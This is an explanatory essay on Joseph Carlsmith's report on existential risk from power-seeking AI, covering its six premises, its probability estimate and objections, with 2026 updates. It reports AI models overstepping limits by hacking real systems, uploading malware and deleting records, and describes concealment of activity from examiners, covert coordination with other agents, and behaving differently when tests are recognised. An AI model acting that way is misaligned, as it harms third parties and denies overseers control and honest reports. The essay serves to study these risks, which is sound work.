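# Joseph Carlsmith's report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" and its probability estimate

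## The report, its terms and its first two premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, is a report on whether advanced AI systems could permanently take power away from humanity. Carlsmith, who came to the subject from philosophy, wrote it at the funder Open Philanthropy for its Worldview Investigations project. He made a draft public in April 2021, posted it to the preprint server arXiv in June 2022 and later wrote a shorter version. He describes the judgments in the report as rough and unstable, and they are his own rather than Open Philanthropy's.

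Many people had argued before 2021 that AI might cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith set out the argument as six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them. He estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to above 10% in May 2022. He cared less about the number than about letting critics who find it far too high or far too low say which premise they dispute.

Carlsmith chose the year 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to be alive then and to find out whether he was right. The date has no special technical meaning, and the main arguments would be much the same with a later one.

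The six premises are motivated by a more general worry that building agents much more intelligent than ourselves is "playing with fire". Humans built Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider because they can plan, learn and cooperate in ways that other species cannot, and the human brain is nowhere near a hard limit on such abilities. Other writers had made the point with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and they did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control a good deal about how they build AI. He puts more weight on the kind of harm involved. A capable AI system with the wrong objectives might be trying to spread and to stop people from removing it, whereas the contamination from a reactor meltdown does terrible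 damage but isn't trying to do either.

Carlsmith sets aside the many other ways AI could go badly and does not compare possible remedies. His argument does not depend on a sudden leap in capabilities or on a single AI system coming to dominate the world, both of which featured heavily in earlier writing.

### The terms

An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Extinction is the obvious example, but an event that humanity survived would also qualify if it permanently destroyed humanity's prospects. A credence is a person's subjective probability that a claim is true. A conditional probability is the probability of a claim assuming that certain other claims are true. For example, a fair die has a one in six chance of showing a six, but a one in three chance assuming it shows an even number.

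Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties, which he abbreviates to APS: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. It should come close to fully automating those tasks, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately set this standard lower than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, and he accepts that some systems that meet it would not be very threatening.

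Carlsmith defines agentic planning as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His central example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system qualifies if it does something close enough to planning that observers can predict its behaviour on that basis. It need not have an explicit goal written into its code, long-term goals, or a single quantity that it maximises. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, counts as a planner, but a thermostat does not, because it does nothing close to planning with a model of the world. A program that writes out a business plan on request does not count either, unless it does so to promote some objective of its own.

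Strategic awareness requires a system to plan with models that are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. AlphaGo lacks it because its models cover only the Go board. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human could, and whether it uses the same knowledge when it makes plans. In a talk at Harvard in March 2022, Carlsmith said that advanced capability makes a failure dangerous, while planning and awareness give a system reasons to seek power.

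Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives, not from incompetence. If a system designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it predicted a share price wrongly, the loss is unintended but the behaviour isn't misaligned, because the system's objective was the one its designer intended. Misalignment is more like an employee cleverly stealing from the company than an employee giving a bad presentation. Carlsmith says he has no rigorous method for telling problems with objectives from other failures, and he doubts that the line will always be clear.

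Misaligned power-seeking is active effort by a system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of its objectives. A fully PS-aligned system ("PS" stands for power-seeking) would show none of it on any physically possible input. This standard is extremely demanding, but it covers only information that arrives through the intended channels. Direct tampering with the system's internals doesn't count, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could change that. The argument uses a weaker standard, practical PS-alignment, which requires only that the system show no misaligned power-seeking on the inputs it will in fact receive. For example, a bookkeeping system that would divert funds if someone gave it control of a central bank is not fully PS-aligned, but it is practically PS-aligned if nobody ever does that and it behaves well otherwise.

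### The six premises

All six concern the period up to 2070, and each assumes that the ones above it are true.

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than to build ones that would not be, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
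4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (in 2021 dollars), because of problems with their objectives.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until, taken together, it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith spends most of his effort on the middle four. Timelines gets barely a page, even though everything else depends on it.

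### Timelines: the evidence in 2021

For Timelines, Carlsmith relied on other people's forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had built a model that used the human brain as an anchor and extrapolated from trends in the scale of machine learning. Its estimate was a more than 65% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast in April 2021 was a 54% chance of parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040, and the median date for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence was 2038.

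The third piece of evidence was a 2017 survey of AI experts. Their median probability that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the question's wording. For "full automation of labor" by the same year, the median was 3% or 10%. These answers are hard to reconcile, and Carlsmith thought the specific numbers deserved little weight.

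None of these forecasts was about APS systems. Most set a higher bar for capability than Carlsmith did, which makes them conservative as evidence for his premise, but they also left open whether the AI would be agentic. So they support the fairly loose conclusion that by 2021 a good deal of informed opinion put very powerful AI within the period, and that a credence below about 10%, which he called "weirdly confident", would have needed special justification.

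### Incentives: why build agents at all?

The contested part of the Incentives premise is whether companies will want to automate science, engineering and strategy with systems that plan and understand their own strategic position. It is easy to accept that companies will want to automate this work in some way.

Carlsmith offers three reasons to think so, and puts the most weight on usefulness. Running a company, designing experiments and winning an election all involve choosing actions by their likely results in an environment that allows little trial and error. Agentic planning serves this purpose, and doing it well among other people requires a broad understanding of the situation, including who holds what power.

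The available techniques may also push in the same direction. Perhaps the most efficient way to automate many tasks is to train one system with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to each task. Training on huge quantities of internet text, already common in 2021, makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. Finally, planning and awareness could arise as by-products of sophistication if training rewards performance strongly enough, even if nobody intended them. Carlsmith regards this last reason as more speculative.

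Carlsmith uses the word "incentives" more broadly than most people do, and he illustrates this with tables. Suppose people will pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material. Then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would pay just as much or more for a fire-resistant one. Similarly, the Incentives premise can be true even if no buyer wants a strategically aware planner as such, as long as planners are the cheapest way to get the work done.

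Carlsmith also discusses serious arguments on the other side. Translating languages and classifying proteins did not seem to need agency. Specialised systems often beat general ones, as specialised workers do in a factory, and may need less planning and awareness. Developers might also avoid building agents because of the dangers, or because such systems might deserve moral concern. He also thinks that arguments of the form "humans do this task using that ability, so AI will need it too" have a poor record. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had very little of the big-picture understanding of the world that one might have expected driving to require.

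The most interesting alternative is modularity. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several separate systems. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that score well on that prediction, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another breaks the plan into sub-tasks. Although no single system is trying to maximise the company's earnings, together they plan with strategic awareness, so the whole can still be an APS system by his definition. Modularity does help by letting a human do one of the jobs and act as a check. Carlsmith expects competition to reduce that advantage, since humans would increasingly slow the machines down.

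Carlsmith writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if non-APS systems could do the valuable work just as well.

### The two premises in late 2026

Carlsmith judged that the AI systems of the time lacked planning, awareness, or both. The agents of late 2026 differ from those systems, and the three properties have not advanced equally.

Advanced capability has the most data behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks. An AI agent's "time horizon" is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November and judged that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue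 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. It also reports that the update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, found some capabilities still growing exponentially. Cotra, whose 2020 model Carlsmith had cited, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this guess much too conservative by March, when METR put one new model at roughly 12 hours, with an error range from 5 to 66.

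A long time horizon does not mean a model can automate a profession. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the tasks are mostly software work and cleaner than real jobs, and that the human times reflect someone new to the project. Models have done less well at work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful, although METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below" a year before. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents inside the AI company OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

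Current AI systems may already have the first property, depending on how one reads "some set of tasks". Self-contained coding might qualify, since METR finds that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than humans. AI research as a whole does not qualify yet, because people still do too much of it.

Agentic planning is easier to judge. An agent that spends hours debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault, is making and revising plans to reach an objective. That counts as planning by any ordinary standard, and certainly by Carlsmith's, which AlphaGo already met. How these agents are built also bears on his point about modularity. METR builds the agents it tests by combining a language model with a "scaffold", software that gives the model tools and manages its repeated attempts. It was unclear in 2021 whether a language model did any planning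 on its own, but that question matters much less for the combined system.

The evidence is weakest for strategic awareness. A model trained on much of the internet can surely discuss what it could do with more computing power, or what would happen if it resisted being switched off. But Carlsmith's definition also requires the system to use this knowledge when it plans, which time horizons don't measure. The best agents seem likely to meet this condition to some degree, but none of the capability measurements above establishes that they do.

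The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects all three to come together at full strength very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

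That is a lot to base on one estimate that outsiders cannot properly check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The sharpest criticism of such forecasts comes from the writer Ramez Naam. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google observes. This is a strong objection to a date of 2027, but a much weaker one to Timelines. A factor of 41 is a little over five doublings, or about 21 months if task lengths double every four months, as in METR's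 original results. Naam argues that performance on real work is growing far more slowly than that, but even at a quarter of that pace the gap would close in about seven years, and 2070 is more than four decades away. Unless there is a deliberate and lasting halt, or an obstacle that nobody has yet encountered, Timelines now looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2021.

The Incentives premise has also held up, at least for planning. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI sells agents and has reason to praise them, but its spending on them is harder to discount. Udinmwen reports that its top researchers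 run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. Carlsmith took comfort in the possibility that agents would turn out not to be especially useful, but that possibility has mostly gone.

The weaker claim in the counter-case, that humans will keep some of the jobs inside the system, has not been refuted. People at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model, and the company says its automated researcher would also work under human supervision. Carlsmith predicted that this kind of arrangement would come under pressure as the machines got faster, and it is too early to tell whether he was right.

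## From misaligned AI to human disempowerment: premises three to six

Most of Carlsmith's report is about what would happen if companies could build APS systems and wanted to, starting with why such a system would seek power.

Much misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity's future. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and is meant to supply two towns. During certain storms, a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one. This could do serious harm, but the system isn't trying to hack into more computers or stop engineers from taking back the grid, so the damage stays limited.

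### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different objectives tend to have reason to seek power, because power helps with most objectives. Carlsmith applies it to APS systems, arguing that if a system plans strategically in pursuit of a bad objective, people should expect by default that it will seek power in unintended ways on at least some inputs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already listed what would help almost any agent: continuing to exist, keeping its present objectives, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources.

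A simple experiment at OpenAI produced something similar. Researchers trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, and then to lock away the ramps the seekers were using to get over them. Training had produced agents that took control of useful objects, though it isn't clear how much planning they did, and nobody was trying to discourage this behavior.

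Carlsmith treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce a grid system that never considers plans involving power, especially since developers will penalise any power-seeking they see. But this feels to Carlsmith like "a delicate dance", because the system would be pursuing a bad objective and would understand that power would help, yet would have to keep overlooking the connection.

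### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this reasoning moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
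- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Carlsmith's conclusion depends on something like the last of the three claims, and Thorstad thinks people have mostly argued for the other two.

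Thorstad mainly criticizes mathematical theorems about power-seeking. Some of them show that agents would tend to keep their options open or avoid being shut down, which falls well short of seeking control over humanity. The theorems also assume almost nothing about how people design AI systems, but the risk depends on how systems will behave given the choices designers actually make. Theorists often picture an AI clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. Thorstad points out that existing models already reproduce many human moral judgments.

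Carlsmith's argument doesn't rest on the theorems, so these technical criticisms barely weaken it. The bank robbery example is a stronger objection. To a similar objection, that most humans don't seem especially power-seeking, Carlsmith replied that power-seeking depends on an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the likely returns are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People live among others about as capable as themselves, under laws that others enforce, whereas a far more capable AI system might find it easy to gain a great deal of power.

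But picking up a cheque hurts nobody, so the example shows only that people take power when it is easy to get. Thorstad was asking whether they would harm others to get it. I therefore think his objection is partly right, and instrumental convergence alone doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Whether a capable system would pursue its goals that way depends on whether its training has given it something like Thorstad's scruples, and whether they would still restrain it when it has opportunities no human has had. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require any single system to want to rule the world, since many systems that each take a moderate amount of power could together leave humans with very little. He also says this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

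### Alignment difficulty: how objectives go wrong

Developers can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they use a proxy, something that usually occurs together with it. In one experiment, researchers wanted an AI system to finish a boat race, and rewarded it whenever it hit a green block on the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. Another system, trained on human ratings to grasp an object, learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to the human to be grasping the object.

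These failures are easy to fix in weak systems but get harder to anticipate as systems improve. Much of the value of advanced AI comes from finding solutions that people would not have thought of, and some of those solutions will satisfy the proxy without doing what the designers wanted. Human ratings also become less reliable once the raters can't follow everything the system does.

Carlsmith expects capable AI systems to understand what people mean, which would help, but the hard part is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. Thorstad can therefore take only limited reassurance from models that reproduce human moral judgments.

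Even if developers could measure exactly what they wanted, a system might still learn a different objective. Much of machine learning works by searching for a system that scores well, without directly setting its objectives. Suppose developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system might learn to look for green arrows instead. It would pass every test in which the arrow marked the exit, but it would skilfully head for the wrong place if the arrow were somewhere else. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but it produced people who want sex and status and who use birth control.

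Carlsmith calls it an open question how often this will happen. The wrong objective may be simpler, and therefore easier to learn. Many objectives would also give a strategically aware system reason to behave well in training, because good behaviour gets it deployed. But the systems that care about the intended goal might perform best, and developers might learn to read a system's objectives from its internal workings.

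Developers can also make systems safer without perfecting their objectives. They could build systems with short-term goals or narrow skills, since a system that is brilliant at cancer research but can't hack or persuade anyone is much less dangerous. They could also limit a system's options and incentives, as a company does when it hires a contractor without giving him access to its bank account. Carlsmith thinks these measures might well work, but he worries that companies will want general-purpose agents with long-term goals, and that precautions that contain one generation of systems may not contain the next.

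### Alignment difficulty: what sets AI apart

It is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies safely, and people have usually learned to make technology safe through trial and error. Carlsmith gives three reasons why this may be harder with AI.

One difficulty is that developers understand their models poorly. Engineers design a bridge part by part from physical principles, whereas developers train a model and then run experiments to find out what they have made. Even if developers could see how a model worked, they might struggle to predict the behavior of a planner much more intelligent than they are.

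Another is that an AI system, unlike a rocket, might deceive its testers. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from replicating faster by measuring each new mutant in a test environment and deleting the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and "play dead" there. Testers of current models have a related difficulty. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that two Anthropic models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test.

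The last is the damage that mistakes can do. The damage from a collapsed bridge is contained, but an AI system that copies itself and gathers resources could become harder to stop over time, like an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory. Developers therefore have much less room for trial and error.

The premise can be true even if alignment is possible, because it is about how hard it is to build a practically PS-aligned system compared with one that would seek power but still looks attractive to deploy. It could be false because alignment turns out to be fairly easy, or because misaligned systems fail so visibly that nobody wants them. Carlsmith is confident that full PS-alignment would be very difficult but much less sure about this comparison.

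A decision at Anthropic, described in the company's September 2026 assessment of several security incidents, shows how the comparison can work in practice. Anthropic trained two versions of its model Claude Mythos 5, one of which had extra training meant to teach it to respect boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving out the training was a mistake and probably made the model unusually misaligned. Both versions misbehaved in similar ways, so Anthropic did not have a fully well-behaved model to choose instead. But later experiments with more of this training considerably reduced one of the worst behaviours, which is some evidence that the problem is tractable at current levels of capability.

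### High-impact failures: why anyone would deploy such a system

Companies have strong reasons not to release dangerous products. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and a house-cleaning robot that kills cats will not make much money. Carlsmith therefore worries most about misaligned systems that work well.

Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees more intelligent than humans. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory and do intellectual work in exchange for food and entertainment. They don't care about helping humans, and would take power if that got them more food, but they can design vaccines, cure cancer and win elections. He thinks it would become harder and harder not to use them. In a pandemic, people would want the chimpanzees' vaccine, and politicians who refused their advice would lose to those who took it. Even if the chimpanzees cooperated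 at first, wider use would eventually give some of them a good opportunity to take power.

Competition makes this worse, because a developer that spends longer on safety may fall behind one that doesn't. A company that deploys a risky system also keeps the profits, while the rest of the world bears most of the risk. As more companies and governments become able to build APS systems, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is reckless or overconfident. A system whose goals would be served by deployment also has an incentive to behave well until it is deployed. Carlsmith notes, though, that drug companies also compete to be first, and that regulation, liability and market pressure have kept that competition from becoming a race to the bottom on safety.

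The premise's threshold of $1 trillion in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and many smaller failures could add up to it.

### Disempowerment: would people correct the problem in time?

A disaster that does a trillion dollars of damage would still fall far short of ending human control. A power-seeking AI system may lack money, computing power or factories, and may be unable to get them without anyone noticing. It would also face human institutions with AI tools, and perhaps other misaligned systems with different aims.

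Disempowerment doesn't require a sudden leap in capabilities or a single dominant AI system. Humans collectively have power over chimpanzees even though no single human rules them, and many competing AI systems could leave humans in a similar position. A sudden leap would make things worse mainly by giving people less time to react.

If progress is more gradual, people should get warning shots, meaning misaligned power-seeking in systems still weak enough for them to notice and correct it. Serious accidents could then lead to recalls, laws and international agreements. People have held back from technologies before, including human cloning and, after several accidents, nuclear power. Carlsmith thinks such responses could well be enough, but he gives three reasons they might not be.

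- Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick fix can hide it. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody will catch.
- More capable systems are better at predicting which behaviour people will detect, so the warnings may stop even though the problem remains.
- Some developers may carry on regardless. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and carbon emissions are still a problem.

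### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 look like warning shots. Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, and deleted records.

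Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, and it called the incidents "valuable warning shots".

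A separate incident in AISI's own tests in July was more troubling in some ways. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI (2026) reported that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. According to Callahan, the model also edited its earlier activity to look harmless once people began to examine it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in a different run, the model leaked its own account credentials so that other agents in the same test could use them, and left instructions for coordinating. Anthropic had found neither concealment nor coordination in its own four cases. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's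 behaviour in AISI's test to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

This behavior could be power-seeking or just a reckless attempt to finish a task. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include hacking, impersonating people and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 even looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to sign up for email. But as far as anyone has found, the models sought access only to solve the exercise, and there is no evidence that they were trying to build lasting power.

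I think recklessness describes the motive better, but it doesn't count against instrumental convergence, which says that agents will seek power as a means to something else. In Thorstad's terms, the incidents are evidence for Goal Pursuit but provide little evidence either way about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They also suggest that current models' scruples are unreliable. A model that thinks its situation isn't real has an excuse for causing harm, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) weakens that excuse. In simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The AISI researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

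Anthropic and AISI, a UK government body, both made some corrections afterward. Anthropic added monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment, set stricter requirements for outside testing partners, expanded its alignment training, and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. AISI improved its security and monitoring. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published by Anthropic, notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

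It is less clear whether the underlying problem is going away. In Anthropic's re-creation of one such test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they recognise the tests. If the second explanation is right, it would be an early example of warnings fading while the problem remains, which Carlsmith worries may happen. In September, AISI also found that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

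### Catastrophe: would losing power be so bad?

Carlsmith thinks that if humanity permanently and unintentionally lost all power to AI systems, this would very probably destroy most of the value of its future. People might still be alive, though, and the systems might even create a good future. He doubts some philosophers' hope that any sufficiently intelligent agent will come to see what is morally right and act on it. If someone programs an AI system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not make it start trying to win, or trying to reduce poverty. He finds other grounds for optimism harder to assess, such as the possibility that the AI systems would be conscious and happy, or would share some human values, but they don't change his conclusion.

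Sufficiently sophisticated AI systems might deserve moral concern and have just claims to political rights and autonomy, so Carlsmith does not claim that humans have a right to rule over them forever. If they do, training and confining them could seriously wrong them, and sharing power with them might eventually be right. Carlsmith wants people to make that choice deliberately, before systems they have lost control of make it for them.

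## How the report reaches 5%, and whether multiplying probabilities misleads

Carlsmith combined his six credences using the chain rule of probability. The rule says that the chance of two things both being true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second assuming the first. For example, the chance of drawing two aces from a pack of cards is 4/52 × 3/51, because after the first ace only three remain among 51 cards. For six premises, with the bar meaning "assuming", the rule is:

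P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The premises don't have to be independent for this to work, but each number must take account of everything before it.

| Premise | Credence | Carlsmith's main reason for doubt | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | AI progress may be too slow | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | Planning and strategic awareness may not be very useful for many tasks | 52% |
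| Alignment difficulty | 40% | Training and testing may remove most misaligned power-seeking | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | People may respond well to warning shots, and have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | A trillion dollars of damage is very far from the loss of all human power | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | He had not thought about this one very much | 5.1% |

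Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, though he calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled". When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Two of Carlsmith's doubts apply to the argument as a whole. The argument describes "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. The people he talks to most about AI risk also mostly worry about it, which could bias him toward worrying too.

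Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, at 40% each, lower the estimate most. Someone who gave both 80% and otherwise agreed with Carlsmith would get about 21%.

### The revision to above 10%

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10% in May 2022 without saying which premises had changed. Timelines alone can't account for the increase, because setting the timelines premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 7.9%, or 9.9% after adding two points for other scenarios.

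Carlsmith gave a reason in a 2023 essay, but it concerned the total probability. If he was 65% confident that APS systems would exist by 2070 and gave only 5% to catastrophe, then he was giving catastrophe about an 8% chance once such systems existed. He realised that he expected to be a lot more than 8% scared when he actually faced machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion.

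This matters because a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who thinks APS systems are likely to arrive, and knows they will be much more worried if that happens, should already be fairly worried. But fear can be a bad guide. A person with a flying phobia knows they will overestimate the chance of a crash once on board, and they shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith accepts that this is a judgment call, but he trusts his future self more because he will have seen more evidence by then. The essay therefore explains why 5% looked too low to him, but it gives others little new reason to doubt any particular premise.

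Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which includes Carlsmith's replies, contains one clue about the premises. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. Carlsmith told him that he had been thinking about revising his credence in Disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed. Doubling that credence to 80% would by itself raise the product to 10.3%, but Carlsmith never said he had done this. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), he still compared other people's numbers with his original ones.

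Carlsmith's most recent estimate, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), is a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future. He gave no date or breakdown, so the figure could be anything from 10% upwards and may include catastrophes after 2070.

### Updating the calculation for 2026

Timelines and Incentives both look considerably stronger in late 2026 than they did in 2021. Treating them as certain, which is a slight exaggeration, and leaving the other four credences alone gives:

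40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%

This is not what Carlsmith's argument now implies, because his other credences covered systems that might arrive at any time before 2070. If the systems arrive decades early, those credences should change too.

One reason is the 2070 deadline. Misaligned power-seeking would have only five years to cause a trillion dollars of damage and then disempower everyone if the first APS systems appeared in 2065, but more than forty if they appeared in 2028. An earlier arrival should raise the probabilities of High-impact failures and Disempowerment, even for someone who has learned nothing new about how dangerous the systems are.

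Early arrival also leaves less time to prepare. Carlsmith noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on understanding and controlling a system's objectives, and most of that time would be lost. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence came after 2070.

Carlsmith, however, told Soares that he expected years of work with systems similar enough to dangerous ones to provide useful evidence, with increasing help from AI tools. If developers learn quickly from today's agents, Alignment difficulty could go down. The size of that effect is hard to estimate, and the deadline and the lost preparation time both have the opposite effect. For someone who otherwise shares Carlsmith's 2021 views, 9.9% is probably too low.

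### Does having more premises make the answer too low?

Critics have also objected to the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that people can make almost anything look unlikely by listing many stages it must pass through and giving each too low a probability. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *the multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and put the chance at 2%. Trump won it the following year. One bad forecast doesn't prove much, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but there are good reasons to think the method can mislead.

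People who worry about overconfidence avoid very high probabilities, and a little caution at each stage can greatly lower the product. Six stages at 90% each give 53%, and six at 80% give 26%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a site of explanatory articles, illustrates this with Trump's later odds. By late March, prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination. That required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, followed by a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without a market price, many careful people would have thought those numbers overconfident.

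Soares thinks this may be the main reason Carlsmith arrived at 5%. Someone who tries to be reasonably uncertain by staying near 50% at each step will get about 1.5% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's answer falls between the two. The number of steps also affected Soares's own estimate, which fell from 77% to 69% when he used six premises instead of three.

Carlsmith had anticipated the worry and included a version with three premises:

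1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
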